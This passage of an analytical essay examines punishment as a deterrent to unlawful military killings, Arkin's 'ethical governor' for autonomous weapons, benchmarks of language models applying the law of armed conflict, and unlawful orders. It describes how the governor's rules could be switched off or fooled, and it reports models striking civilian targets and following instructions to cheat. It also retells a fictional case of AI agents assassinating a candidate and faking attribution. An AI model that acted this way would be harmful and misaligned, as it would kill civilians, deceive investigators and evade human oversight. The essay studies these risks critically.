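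Reforming any one stage has a limited effect because a case must get through all seven. If a case has a 50 per cent chance of passing each stage, its overall chance is about 0.8 per cent. A prosecutor who brought charges in every sound case would raise that to only 1.6 per cent. Raising the chance at every stage to 80 per cent would bring it to 21 per cent. Britain already had an independent prosecuting authority for its armed forces during the SAS raids, but it could do little while directors of special forces kept the evidence to themselves.

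Protected reporting would help at an earlier stage. Soldiers need someone outside their own unit to report to, and a guarantee that they will keep their jobs. Even N1466, a senior officer with a legal duty to report, waited four years to go to the police. Some countries still punish people who go outside official channels. In 2024 an Australian court jailed David McBride, a former military lawyer who had given journalists secret documents about the war in Afghanistan. At the time, no Australian soldier had stood trial for a killing there.

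Recordings can help at several stages of a case, because they show that a killing happened and make the allegation harder for investigators to dismiss. At Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, guards photographed one another abusing prisoners, and the pictures helped to convict them. But investigators dismissed other detainees' complaints about guards there for lack of evidence.

### Machines as witnesses

Arkin's proposal for robots that report violations is one of these remedies. He thinks their presence alone might reduce misconduct. A robot could also send its recording to a prosecutor before anyone at the scene could plant evidence, such as a radio.

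Suppose investigators now learn of half of all unlawful killings, and would learn of 95 per cent if a robot were present. If nothing else changed, the chance of confinement would rise from about 2 per cent to just under 4. If investigators also found a crime in 60 per cent of cases instead of 19, because of the robot's recordings, the chance would be about 11 per cent (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.20). Most of the gain would come from better evidence.

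The British and American cases give reason to doubt that this would be enough. Cameras recorded the aftermath of the SAS raids, but 10,000 photographs led to no trial for more than a decade. Members of Congress have watched video of the second strike on September 2, but no prosecution has followed. A recording helps only if it reaches someone who is independent and willing to act on it. An army that buys the robots can choose where they send their data, and commanders can leave the robots behind on the raids where they would matter most.

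Files are also easier to destroy than memories. The British inquiry is examining claims that special forces deleted incriminating documents from their computers. N1466 and the Australian SAS soldiers could still say years later what they had seen or read. A robot that accompanies a platoon adds a recording of what happened, but an army that replaces the platoon with robots loses all the people who might later talk. The safest arrangement would probably use both soldiers and robots, with a court or an outside inspector holding copies of the recordings.

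### Whether a faint threat restrains

Nobody has measured how a 4 per cent chance of punishment affects soldiers compared with no chance. There are some signs that even a small chance affects them. The soldier in Iraq who complained that others hesitated to fire for fear of jail was serving in one of the wars the database covers. Those who hesitated can't have known the conviction rate, and a few publicised trials may have made punishment seem more likely than it was.

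Cover-ups are also evidence that people fear punishment. If someone does plant a radio beside a dead prisoner, he thinks there might be an investigation and that it could hurt him. Likewise, if the memo on the boat strikes does promise immunity, whoever wrote it presumably thought the people carrying out the strikes would want it.

Someone who fears punishment can hide a killing instead of refraining from it, so a weak threat of punishment may prevent a massacre in a market square but do almost nothing to prevent killings during a raid on an isolated farm. One officer told the British inquiry that the SAS had a "golden pass allowing them to get away with murder". If he was right, those soldiers faced no threat of punishment, even though the law applied to them.

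Fear of punishment most often fails to restrain soldiers in secretive units that have learned from experience that nobody will act against them, and in operations approved at the highest level of government. Even though most investigations end in dismissal, an ordinary soldier at a checkpoint has more reason to worry about a court than soldiers in either situation, because drivers are watching and there is a patrol report to write.

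## How rules are built into machines and how well they hold

Whether an automated gun holds its fire depends on its software, not on witnesses or patrol reports. Engineers have two main ways of building restraint into that software. They can write each rule as a condition that a program checks before every shot, or they can train an AI model on huge amounts of text, including the law of armed conflict, and rely on it to apply what it has learned. The best-known attempt at written rules is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed with US Army funding.

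### The ethical governor

The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor is a separate program that sits between the software that proposes actions and the weapons, so every proposal to fire has to pass through it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the steps:

1. The governor converts data from sensors, maps and orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
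2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions that programmers have drawn from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the shot.
4. It looks for an obligation to fire in the rules of engagement, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none applies, it blocks the shot.
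5. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and searches for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm. If even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance, it blocks the shot.

Write *D* for "the robot has identified the target", *F* for each prohibition that might apply, *O* for each obligation, and *P* for "the expected harm is acceptable". Permission to fire, *G*, is then

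G = D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ) and P

One prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law, which allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter but doesn't require it. The gun would not fire on the army cook carrying soup across a yard unless its orders listed ordinary enemy soldiers as targets. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues for an explicit obligation partly because it makes clear who accepted responsibility for the killing.

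### A convoy beside a hospital

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The team invented the figures for the drone's weapons. A missile had a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a bomb had a 90 per cent chance, but the bomb could damage buildings within 500 feet and kill civilians within 2,000 feet.

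The software that proposed actions always proposed to attack, so any restraint had to come from the governor. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy, and the orders required attacks on enemy convoys. The governor tried different aiming points. It rejected those where the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The orders rated the target's military necessity at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which allowed a low level of civilian harm, so the drone had permission to fire.

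That decision was only as good as the information behind it:

| Input | Source | An error that could let a wrongful shot through |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles are an enemy convoy | Camera and recognition software | They are lorries full of refugees |
| Position of the hospital | Map | Doctors opened a clinic in a school last week |
| Reach of the blast | Weapon data | The bomb does more damage than the data predict |
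| Number of civilians nearby | Sensors | A bus is standing behind the taxi |
| Military necessity of 2 | An officer | The officer exaggerated |

If each of these five inputs is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). Some errors would only stop a lawful attack, but the governor cannot distinguish these from other errors.

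Even with perfect inputs, the hospital rule in this scenario has a gap. It blocks a bomb that would damage the building, but with the team's values it would accept one that fell 600 feet away, which would put the patients well inside the 2,000-foot circle where civilians might die. The patients would then count only toward the estimate of harm, which allows some deaths, while the hospital rule allows none. Once somebody noticed the gap, a programmer could close it in minutes by using the larger circle.

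### The operator's override

A human operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction. Arkin and colleagues express this with the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If *V* means that the operator overrides, then

final permission = G XOR V

The operator can override the governor in either direction, allowing a shot it has forbidden or blocking one it has permitted.

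Taken literally, the formula can let the gun fire against both the rules and the operator's wishes. Suppose the governor permits a shot at a lorry, and the operator overrides it because she sees children nearby. The lorry then drives up to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its permission. If her override is still on, exactly one input is now true, so the gun can fire. The same paper also describes the emergency stop as setting the permission directly to false, which would avoid the problem.

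One person can stop the system from firing, but forcing it to take a forbidden shot requires two, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, who each enter a code. The screen lists every rule they are about to break, they tick each one, and the system reports them to higher authorities and military lawyers. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that notifying the lawyers "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements".

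Once people override the machine's rules, the design relies on fear of punishment to restrain them. Requiring two codes for the override protects civilians from a rogue operator, but much less from a superior who has one code and orders a subordinate to enter the other. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave the override out entirely, so that the machine could err only by failing to fire. That would take the power to break the rules away from the people at the console, but whoever maintains the software would still have it.

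### What the simulations showed

Another scenario was based on a 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, a decision people made without the governor software. In the simulation, the governor worked as intended and blocked the drone's proposed attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

The team also built a program that explains the rules to an operator before a mission and makes her accept them one by one. They tested it on a re-enactment of a video in which a helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the one who survived. The program correctly displayed the rules on prisoners. One of the experimenters played the operator, so the test couldn't show whether reading the rules would make a real operator behave better.

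The simulator supplied the facts in these demonstrations, so they establish only that a computer can apply a rule to facts it already has. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues wrote that telling fighters from civilians accurately was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Recognition software has improved a great deal since, so the remark is a poor guide to what cameras can do now, but the governor's results still don't show how often it would receive the right facts in a war. Arkin told Hyman that he had handed the project in to the Department of Defense and got "little or no feedback".

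### How a correct rule lets a wrongful shot through

Suppose the checkpoint gun may fire only at a car that its software is at least 95 per cent certain carries a bomb. In trials, half of the cars carried bombs, and the software flagged 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so a flagged car was 99 per cent likely to carry a bomb. On the real road, only one car in 1,000 carries a bomb. Out of 100,000 cars, the software flags 99 of the 100 with bombs and 999 of the 99,900 without. A flagged car is then only about 9 per cent likely to carry a bomb (99 out of 1,098), but the software still reports 99 per cent, so the gun fires at about ten innocent drivers for every bomber.

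These figures are invented, but the mistake is common in statistics. Engineers can correct for it if they know how rare car bombs are, but that varies from town to town and week to week. A frightened soldier is also unlikely to calculate the odds well, though she does know that nearly all the cars she stopped last month were harmless.

Proportionality is harder to write as a rule. The governor's prototype used a table that matched a target's necessity rating to the civilian harm it justified: none for a 1, low for a 2, medium for a 3 or 4, and high for a 5. The team made these values up for the demonstration, and the law offers no official ones. A bridge may be worth far more on the day an army retreats across it than a week later. An officer can also switch off the proportionality check without touching the code, by rating a target 5. That rating would at least stay on file for an investigator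 to question, whereas a shouted order leaves no record.

Slides from ASU College of Law (2013) separate the problem of putting norms into a machine from the problem of getting it to recognise that a situation raises a moral question. For example, guests at a wedding may fire rifles into the air. Software that looks for groups of armed men will flag them, and a rule against attacking civilians won't help if nothing in the program connects rifles with weddings. Programmers can add an exception for weddings after the first such killing, but they can't write exceptions for situations they haven't thought of.

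An enemy who learns the rules can also exploit them. The prototype's hospital rule has no exceptions, so fighters could park beside a hospital and shoot from there in safety. Under the law, however, a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. Adding that exception would require software that can judge what counts as a harmful act and a fair warning. An enemy could also broadcast false satellite signals that shift the drone's calculated position by half a mile, so that the hospital on its map no longer appears to be near the target. Soldiers can be tricked too, but some of them can check their surroundings by looking outside.

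### One fault in every gun

Suppose a fault makes the software mistake one type of ambulance for an armoured car. An army has 200 guns running it, and each gun meets such an ambulance about once a month. If the army takes *T* days to find and correct the fault, the number of ambulances attacked is roughly

200 × (1/30) × T

That comes to 20 if the correction takes three days and 400 if it takes two months.

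Defenders of programmed rules can reply that engineers could send the correction to all 200 guns in one night, whereas an army would have to retrain 200 soldiers and then their replacements. With so many guns in use, the first wrongful attack would also come within hours, so the army would learn of the fault early.

But it would be a warning only if somebody investigated. If officers dismiss reports of dead civilians as readily as American investigators did in Iraq and Afghanistan, *T* could be very long. Fast correction therefore depends on people who want to know about the army's mistakes, and they may want to know partly because they fear being held to account.

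Changes to the rules can also remove protections. Every rule in the governor's memory has a field that marks it as active or inactive, and the program ignores inactive rules. Someone could therefore remove the protection of hospitals just by changing that field. The design requires two people to approve changes to rules taken from the law of armed conflict, but the army that owns the guns chooses those people.

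In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the military lawyer Corn (2016) argues that whether an attack is legal depends mainly on the people who use the weapon in most cases, but mainly on the people who developed and bought it when the weapon is truly autonomous. A field commander can train a new soldier and set an example, but has to trust that an autonomous weapon will comply with the law. Corn concludes that lawyers must be closely involved in development. His argument also implies that a government wanting fewer restraints would need far fewer people to cooperate. The ASU College of Law slides warn that many governments and armed groups might not program in the limits that the United States would.

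Written rules constrain a machine very strongly in the situations they were written for. A gun with a correct map and a correct rule against firing on hospitals will spare a hospital at night, without witnesses, and on the day after an ambush. But the rules' reliability varies widely: they hold up well against a furious operator, less well in an unfamiliar town or against a clever enemy, and hardly at all against the people who control the software.

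### Rules that a model learns from text

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is trained to predict text and then to favor some answers over others. It has no list of prohibitions that can be switched on and off. What it has learned about hospitals, for example, is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. But it can respond to situations that no programmer listed. Given a description of men firing rifles beside a bride and a row of tables, it may well identify the scene as a wedding.

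Arkin and colleagues left this kind of learning out of the governor because they wanted rules that people could inspect. They cited the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that an operator can't predict what a learning machine will do. Armed forces have since become interested in language models, mostly for advising officers and drafting plans. Most tests of how these models apply the law of armed conflict therefore concern officers' decisions rather than direct control of a weapon.

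The easiest kind of test measures whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports testing 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions, though its results table lists 20. The questions came from American military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Each had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The models scored between 81.1 per cent (Mistral 7B) and 95.4 per cent (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0). Most were small or old, and the newest dated from 2025.

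These scores are less reassuring than they look. One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can pick it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question, about how promptly an ethics official must reply to an inquiry about a general's financial disclosure form, doesn't involve the use of force. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to weigh competing values, and they warn that the test includes no enemy deception or unreliable sensors.

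### Models in simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had models choose actions rather than answer questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice between them would affect how many civilians it put at risk.

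The models' strikes also became more dangerous to civilians as a crisis went on. Drinkall scored each strike for likely civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Manekin found a similar drift among Israeli soldiers on long deployments, but the models became less restrained without any fatigue or grief. They may have been following a pattern common in accounts of war, in which each side strikes harder than before.

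Two of these three models came out in 2024, and none had special preparation for military use. Drinkall says the results illustrate possible risks and don't predict how a model adapted by an army would behave.

The most recent of the three tests used better models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine of them 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with human shields, protected buildings and other legal traps. The researchers counted how often each model's recommendation respected a legal limit that applied:

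- Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest commercial models in early 2026, did so in 85 to 92 per cent of cases.
- Three large models that anyone can download did so in about 76 to 82 per cent.
- Three models small enough to run on a laptop did so in 31 to 39 per cent.

Models seem to be much better at answering questions about the rules than at applying them. DeepSeek V3 answered 94.8 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its successor, V3.2, complied with the law in only 82.2 per cent of these cases. Li and colleagues found that the models that broke the law most often were the worst at identifying when a legal limit applied. This is the recognition problem from the law school's slides, in a very different kind of machine. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total.

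Even with the best score, 92 per cent, a model that faced ten such legal limits on a mission would have only about a 43 per cent chance of respecting all ten (0.92¹⁰), assuming the outcomes are independent. A normal patrol would test fewer limits than these scenarios do, so this figure overstates the danger of routine use.

The figures may be unreliable for several reasons. Three of the nine AI models tested also graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. The paper dates the testing to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March 5. The researchers removed the names of countries, yet the commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none from the former Soviet Union. The models apparently recognised some of the wars, and their answers may reflect historians' judgements of them.

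The main results of all three tests compare models with other models, not with officers facing the same problems. They therefore don't show whether a model with an error rate of 8 per cent would do better or worse than trained officers.

### Small computers and short deadlines

The models that did best run in data centres, so a weapon that used one would need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A model on board the weapon has to be small, and engineers often shrink it further by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues cut the precision of three small models from 16 bits to 4, the share of cases in which Llama 3.2 respected the law fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent, a drop of 76 per cent. The quality of its tactical decisions fell less, by about 40 per cent. The other two models showed the same pattern.

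A technician who compresses a model just to run it on a cheaper computer could therefore remove most of its restraint by accident. The compressed models still took an average of 17 to 20 seconds per decision and met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios, while the soldier at the checkpoint has only a few seconds to decide.

On this evidence, learned rules are a weaker constraint than a well-written prohibition in the cases it covers, since even the best model broke the law in about one hard case in 12. But learned rules cover far more cases. They also look less reliable than written rules, because how well they hold can change with the length of a crisis or the size of the computer, and nobody can inspect the model to find the rule that changed. The large differences between models suggest that better ones will narrow the gap in strength, but give less reason to expect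 that they will be harder to tamper with.

### Testing before use

Engineers can look for all these failures before anyone gets hurt, which is the best reply to them. If a machine goes through *n* realistic trials without a wrongful shot, its true rate of wrongful shots is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/n. (This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*.) To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an army would need about 30,000 clean trials. It could run these in a simulator over a weekend, but no soldier could go through 30,000 staged checkpoints, and doing so would change how she behaved.

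Testing can also keep a bad system out of use. But the guarantee from 30,000 trials covers only conditions like those in the trials, so it no longer holds when the enemy changes tactics. Software corrections make a fleet easy to improve, but engineers have to repeat the testing after each significant change to the software, including these corrections.

Corn points out that no amount of training makes a soldier completely predictable either, and thinks an autonomous weapon should have to comply with the law as well as a soldier does, not perfectly. He also shows that the danger to civilians depends heavily on where a military uses a weapon. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, can't tell a civilian from a fighter, and neither can a landmine. Few people object to the Phalanx because almost nothing except a missile flies fast and low towards a warship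 at sea, whereas landmines lie where people walk.

Arkin (2015) likewise wants autonomous weapons used only for narrow missions, such as guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and only alongside soldiers. He would keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where many civilians are present. This would keep them away from many of the checkpoints where soldiers have shot families by mistake, and therefore from many of the cases where a machine that cannot panic might have saved lives.

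Engineers could also combine the two kinds of rule. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a model's proposals against military rules and passes doubtful ones to a person. Suppose a model overlooks a protected hospital in 8 per cent of cases, and a written rule fails to catch it in 10 per cent. If the two fail independently, a hospital is in danger in only 0.8 per cent of cases. But if the written rule relies on the model's description of the scene, it will miss every hospital that the model misses, and the figure rises to at least 8 per cent. The checking program needs its own source of facts, such as a list of hospitals that doctors or aid workers keep up to date, and someone has to make sure the guns receive it.

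## Unlawful orders and who refuses them

A weapon's programmed rules and a soldier's fear of punishment are both tested hardest when a commander orders a crime. On July 1, 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. United States that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. In a dissent quoted by Law&Crime, Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave this example: "Orders the Navy's Seal Team 6 to assassinate a political rival? Immune."

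Other lawyers dispute her reading of the ruling. Maurer (2024), in *Can the Military Disobey Orders in the SEAL Team 6 Hypothetical?*, thinks such a president would have at most a presumption of immunity, which prosecutors could overcome. He also points out that presidential immunity would not make the order lawful, so a court-martial could still convict the SEALs of murder. If a president didn't care about impeachment, elections or his place in history, the troops who received the order would be the only serious obstacle.

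### Henchmen

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask what would happen if the SEALs were AI agents. *Law-Following AI* describes AI henchmen that would break the law whenever that served the person they worked for. They would still obey many laws to avoid attention, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Prosecutors couldn't offer them a shorter sentence for testifying, and their owner might be able to erase their memory.

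The article describes a fictional 2032 election in which a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers so that investigators will blame another country.

The wider argument about coups is that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. Replacing them with loyal AI agents would shrink or remove this obstacle, but only if people refuse such orders more often than machines would. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say only that "hopefully" no human soldier would obey this particular order.

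### Punishment for obeying and punishment for refusing

Fear of punishment can also push a soldier towards the crime, because armies punish disobedience. Let *p₁* be the chance that she is punished for obeying and *f₁* the severity of that punishment, and let *p₂* and *f₂* be the same for refusing. If she wants only to avoid punishment, she will refuse when

p₁ × f₁ > p₂ × f₂

A commander has much more control over a soldier's punishment for refusing an unlawful order than over her punishment for obeying it. He knows at once that she has refused, he is the main witness, and he can punish her without a court by taking her off the team or blocking her promotion. Punishment for the crime itself has to go through every stage from discovery to prison, and in Australia it took 14 years just to reach a murder charge against Ben Roberts-Smith.

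American law adds to the risk of refusing. Under the manual for courts-martial, an order is presumed lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate" unless it is patently illegal (Maurer, 2026, *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*). A military judge later decides whether the soldier was right. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer is punishable by up to five years in prison, or by death in wartime.

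Suppose, using invented figures, that the crime carries a sentence of ten years in prison and disobedience carries two, and that a soldier who refuses has an 80 per cent chance of a ruined career, which she dislikes as much as three months in prison. The career risk adds the equivalent of 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2 years in prison, to the expected penalty for refusing in every case.

| The order | Expected cost of obeying | Expected cost of refusing |
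|---|---|---|
| Legality unclear | 10% chance of trial × 10% of conviction × 10 years = 0.1 years | 80% × 50% × 2 years + 0.2 = 1 year |
| Plainly criminal, with witnesses | 10% × 90% × 10 years = 0.9 years | 20% × 5% × 2 years + 0.2 = 0.22 years |
| Plainly criminal, with the evidence hidden | 1% × 90% × 10 years = 0.09 years | 20% × 5% × 2 years + 0.2 = 0.22 years |

Fear of punishment gives a soldier a reason to refuse an order only when the order is plainly criminal and there are witnesses. If the commander hides the evidence, a soldier who thinks only of herself does better by committing the crime.

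Either of two changes would reverse that last result. One is raising the chance of a trial from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The other is protecting her career if she refuses, which would cut what she loses by refusing to 0.02 years. An army that can't catch many murderers can therefore still make the fear of punishment a stronger deterrent by protecting soldiers who refuse unlawful orders.

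Both fears were visible in the United States in late 2025. On November 18, six members of Congress released a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders. President Trump called this "seditious" and worthy of the death penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* (2025). He was threatening politicians, but a soldier thinking of refusing an order could easily take the threat as a warning. One of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said serving troops had told her they were worried about their own liability for actions such as those in the Caribbean (Asia Times, *When US troops refuse illegal commands*, 2025). Her account is second-hand and comes from one side of a political fight, but it suggests that some soldiers think about legal liability before they act.

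### Orders that are plainly criminal

The doctrine of manifestly unlawful orders is meant to offset the incentive to obey. It removes the excuse of following orders, which raises the expected punishment for obeying, and it removes the presumption that the order was lawful, which lowers the risk of refusing. Lieutenant Calley claimed that his captain had told him by radio to "waste" the villagers at My Lai. The captain denied it, and the defence failed regardless, according to War on the Rocks.

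The law professor Mark Osiel gave the best-known account of the doctrine of manifest unlawfulness in *Obeying Orders* (1999). As Maurer summarises it, an order is manifestly unlawful if it would be criminal whatever the tactical circumstances, so a soldier can recognise that it is unlawful without assessing the situation. The soldier can tell from how grave the act is, how clearly the law forbids it, and how irregular the procedure was.

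An order to shoot a captured child has all three. A president who wants a rival dead could at least make the procedure look regular by having lawyers write a memo calling the rival a terrorist and sending the order through the usual chain of command. Ghiotto (2025) uses the SEAL Team 6 case to argue that troops lack the tools to tell whether such an order is lawful, and examines how a president could present it as lawful. A SEAL might be told that the proof against the rival was in intelligence reports he was not cleared to read.

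Maurer, who served as an engineer officer in Iraq before he became a military lawyer, thinks soldiers are least likely to question an order when it resembles their normal work and comes from someone of high rank whom they trust to have taken legal advice. He bases this on experience, because he knows of no study that has tested it. If he is right, the doctrine protects people less against a president than against a rogue lieutenant.

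The boat strikes fit this pattern. A military lawyer had approved the second strike on September 2, but legal analysts call it clearly unlawful. *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025) discusses why the military carried it out. The head of the regional command, who had expressed reservations about the campaign, retired early, according to Maurer, but the strikes continued without him.

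The American military code also has a gap. Disobeying a lawful order is a crime, but obeying an unlawful one is not a separate crime, so prosecutors can charge a soldier only with what she did in carrying it out. Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order, make giving one an offence, and treat obeying one as dereliction of duty.

In a passage quoted in Global Military Justice Reform's *Disobedience to presidential orders* (2018), the national security lawyer Christopher Fonzone warns that giving troops more room to disobey would threaten discipline, weaken civilian control and make senior leaders less careful about whether their orders are legal. The last claim is doubtful, since a general who expects his troops to refuse has more reason to check the law first. The worry about civilian control is stronger, because soldiers who may refuse any order they consider unlawful could also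 refuse a lawful order to withdraw from a city.

### What American troops say they would do

In June 2025 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty troops about unlawful orders, and they described the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Air Force Times, 2025). Only 9 per cent said they would "obey any order". Another 9 per cent didn't know and 2 per cent declined to comment. The remaining 80 per cent are the "4 in 5" in the headline. Unprompted, 26 per cent named harming civilians as an order they would have to disobey.

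But when the researchers described particular crimes, only a third to a half of the troops said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. So at least 30 per cent of them apparently accept a general duty to disobey unlawful orders but would not commit to it in these cases.

The order of the questions made a large difference. Among troops asked about the nuclear bomb first, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those first asked to think about the duty to disobey. In another part of the survey, a reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. Both groups faced the same risk of punishment. The questions may have appealed to their consciences or reminded them that they could go to prison, but the survey can't show which.

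Some soldiers said they would confront their superiors, while others would ask questions, create diversions, go absent or become "violently ill". A soldier who pretends to be ill avoids most of the punishment for refusing, but her commander can give the job to someone else.

The survey measures what people say they would do. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the survey, says that whether they would really disobey is "a murkier question". The nuclear question is also ambiguous, because the United States has bombed two cities with nuclear weapons and some troops may think a president could lawfully do it again. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a given soldier would refuse, and a president who wants a rival killed needs only a few willing soldiers, whom he can choose.

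### Obedience without any threat

People also obey when nobody threatens them. At Yale University in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer was to give another man a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

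Milgram told his participants that the money was theirs just for coming, and nobody could punish them for leaving. If so many people were willing to hurt a stranger because a man in a laboratory coat asked them to, comparing the expected punishments for obeying and refusing misses much of what makes people obey.

Critics have attacked Milgram's experiments for decades. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many volunteers guessed the shocks were fake, because a university would not let them injure anyone. Gina Perry, who went through Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think volunteers carried on because they believed in the science, and they note that the prompt most like a direct order was the least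 effective.

These objections make the 65 per cent figure a poor estimate of how many people would kill on command. But Jerry Burger found in 2009 that 70 per cent of a new group were ready to go past 150 volts, the point at which the actor first demanded to be let out. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the main concern is a commander who convinces his troops that the cause is good, since he may not need threats.

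In a version of Milgram's experiment where the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about one in five volunteers went to the end. In another, two actors posing as volunteers refused in front of the real one, and only 4 of 40 went to the end. The criminologist Eva Whitehead studied real cases of troops who disobeyed illegal orders and, according to Air Force Times, similarly found that when some soldiers refuse, others find it easier to do the same, and that open refusal works best. So although loyalty can keep a whole company silent, soldiers who are close can also follow one another in refusing.

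### Stanislav Petrov

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. Instead, he correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain.

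Fear of punishment can't explain what Stanislav Petrov did. If he had passed on the missile warning as his instructions required, nobody could have blamed him. By calling it false, he took full responsibility, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook. He told interviewers that the country was lucky he was on shift, because he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders.

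The Petrov case is limited as evidence because nobody had given him an unlawful order, and other officers would have had to decide whether to retaliate. People also remember him because he guessed correctly, but an officer who dismissed a real attack would have shown the same independence.

Petrov's case shows what a person can add to a programmed rule. The computer had rated its warning as highly reliable, and software following the written procedure would have passed it on. Petrov doubted the warning although no rule told him to.

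### Dishonest instructions to people and models

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that machines comply more readily than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people tell either another person or a language model how to report die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out instructions to cheat completely.

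The researchers then added guardrails, which were instructions telling the model to behave ethically. These reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. Explicitly forbidding the specific form of cheating worked better than a general appeal to honesty. A commander who wants a crime committed is unlikely to add an instruction forbidding it, so someone else would have to add it.

The experiments tested lying about dice rolls, using models from 2024 or earlier, and a model that reports a false six may still refuse to help kill someone. The results also don't show that fear of punishment explains the difference between people and machines, because the human agents who refused to cheat didn't face a court either. They more likely refused out of honesty. The experiments therefore support O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's prediction about unguarded machines better than their explanation of it.

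Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheated more when they could give the machine a general goal, such as making money, without having to tell it to lie. An earlier article by Köbis and two co-authors, quoted in *Law-Following AI*, suggested that people often name the result they want and "turn a blind eye" to how a delegate gets it. An officer could likewise tell a system to stop all movement on a road by morning and, if it fired on refugees, say that he had never ordered it to.

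### A machine designed to refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors propose law-following AI as the remedy. These agents would be loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. The co-authors expect capable models to read the law, reason about it and consult lawyers in hard cases.

One obstacle to having AI agents refuse unlawful orders is that the law imposes duties only on persons, so an agent can't break it. The proposed solution is to make agents "legal actors", which would have duties but need not have rights. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) considers a simpler alternative, which is to call an agent's act illegal if it would be illegal for a human. O'Keefe prefers real duties because agents may copy themselves or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. Under either approach, it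 would be illegal for an agent to obey an order to kill a rival.

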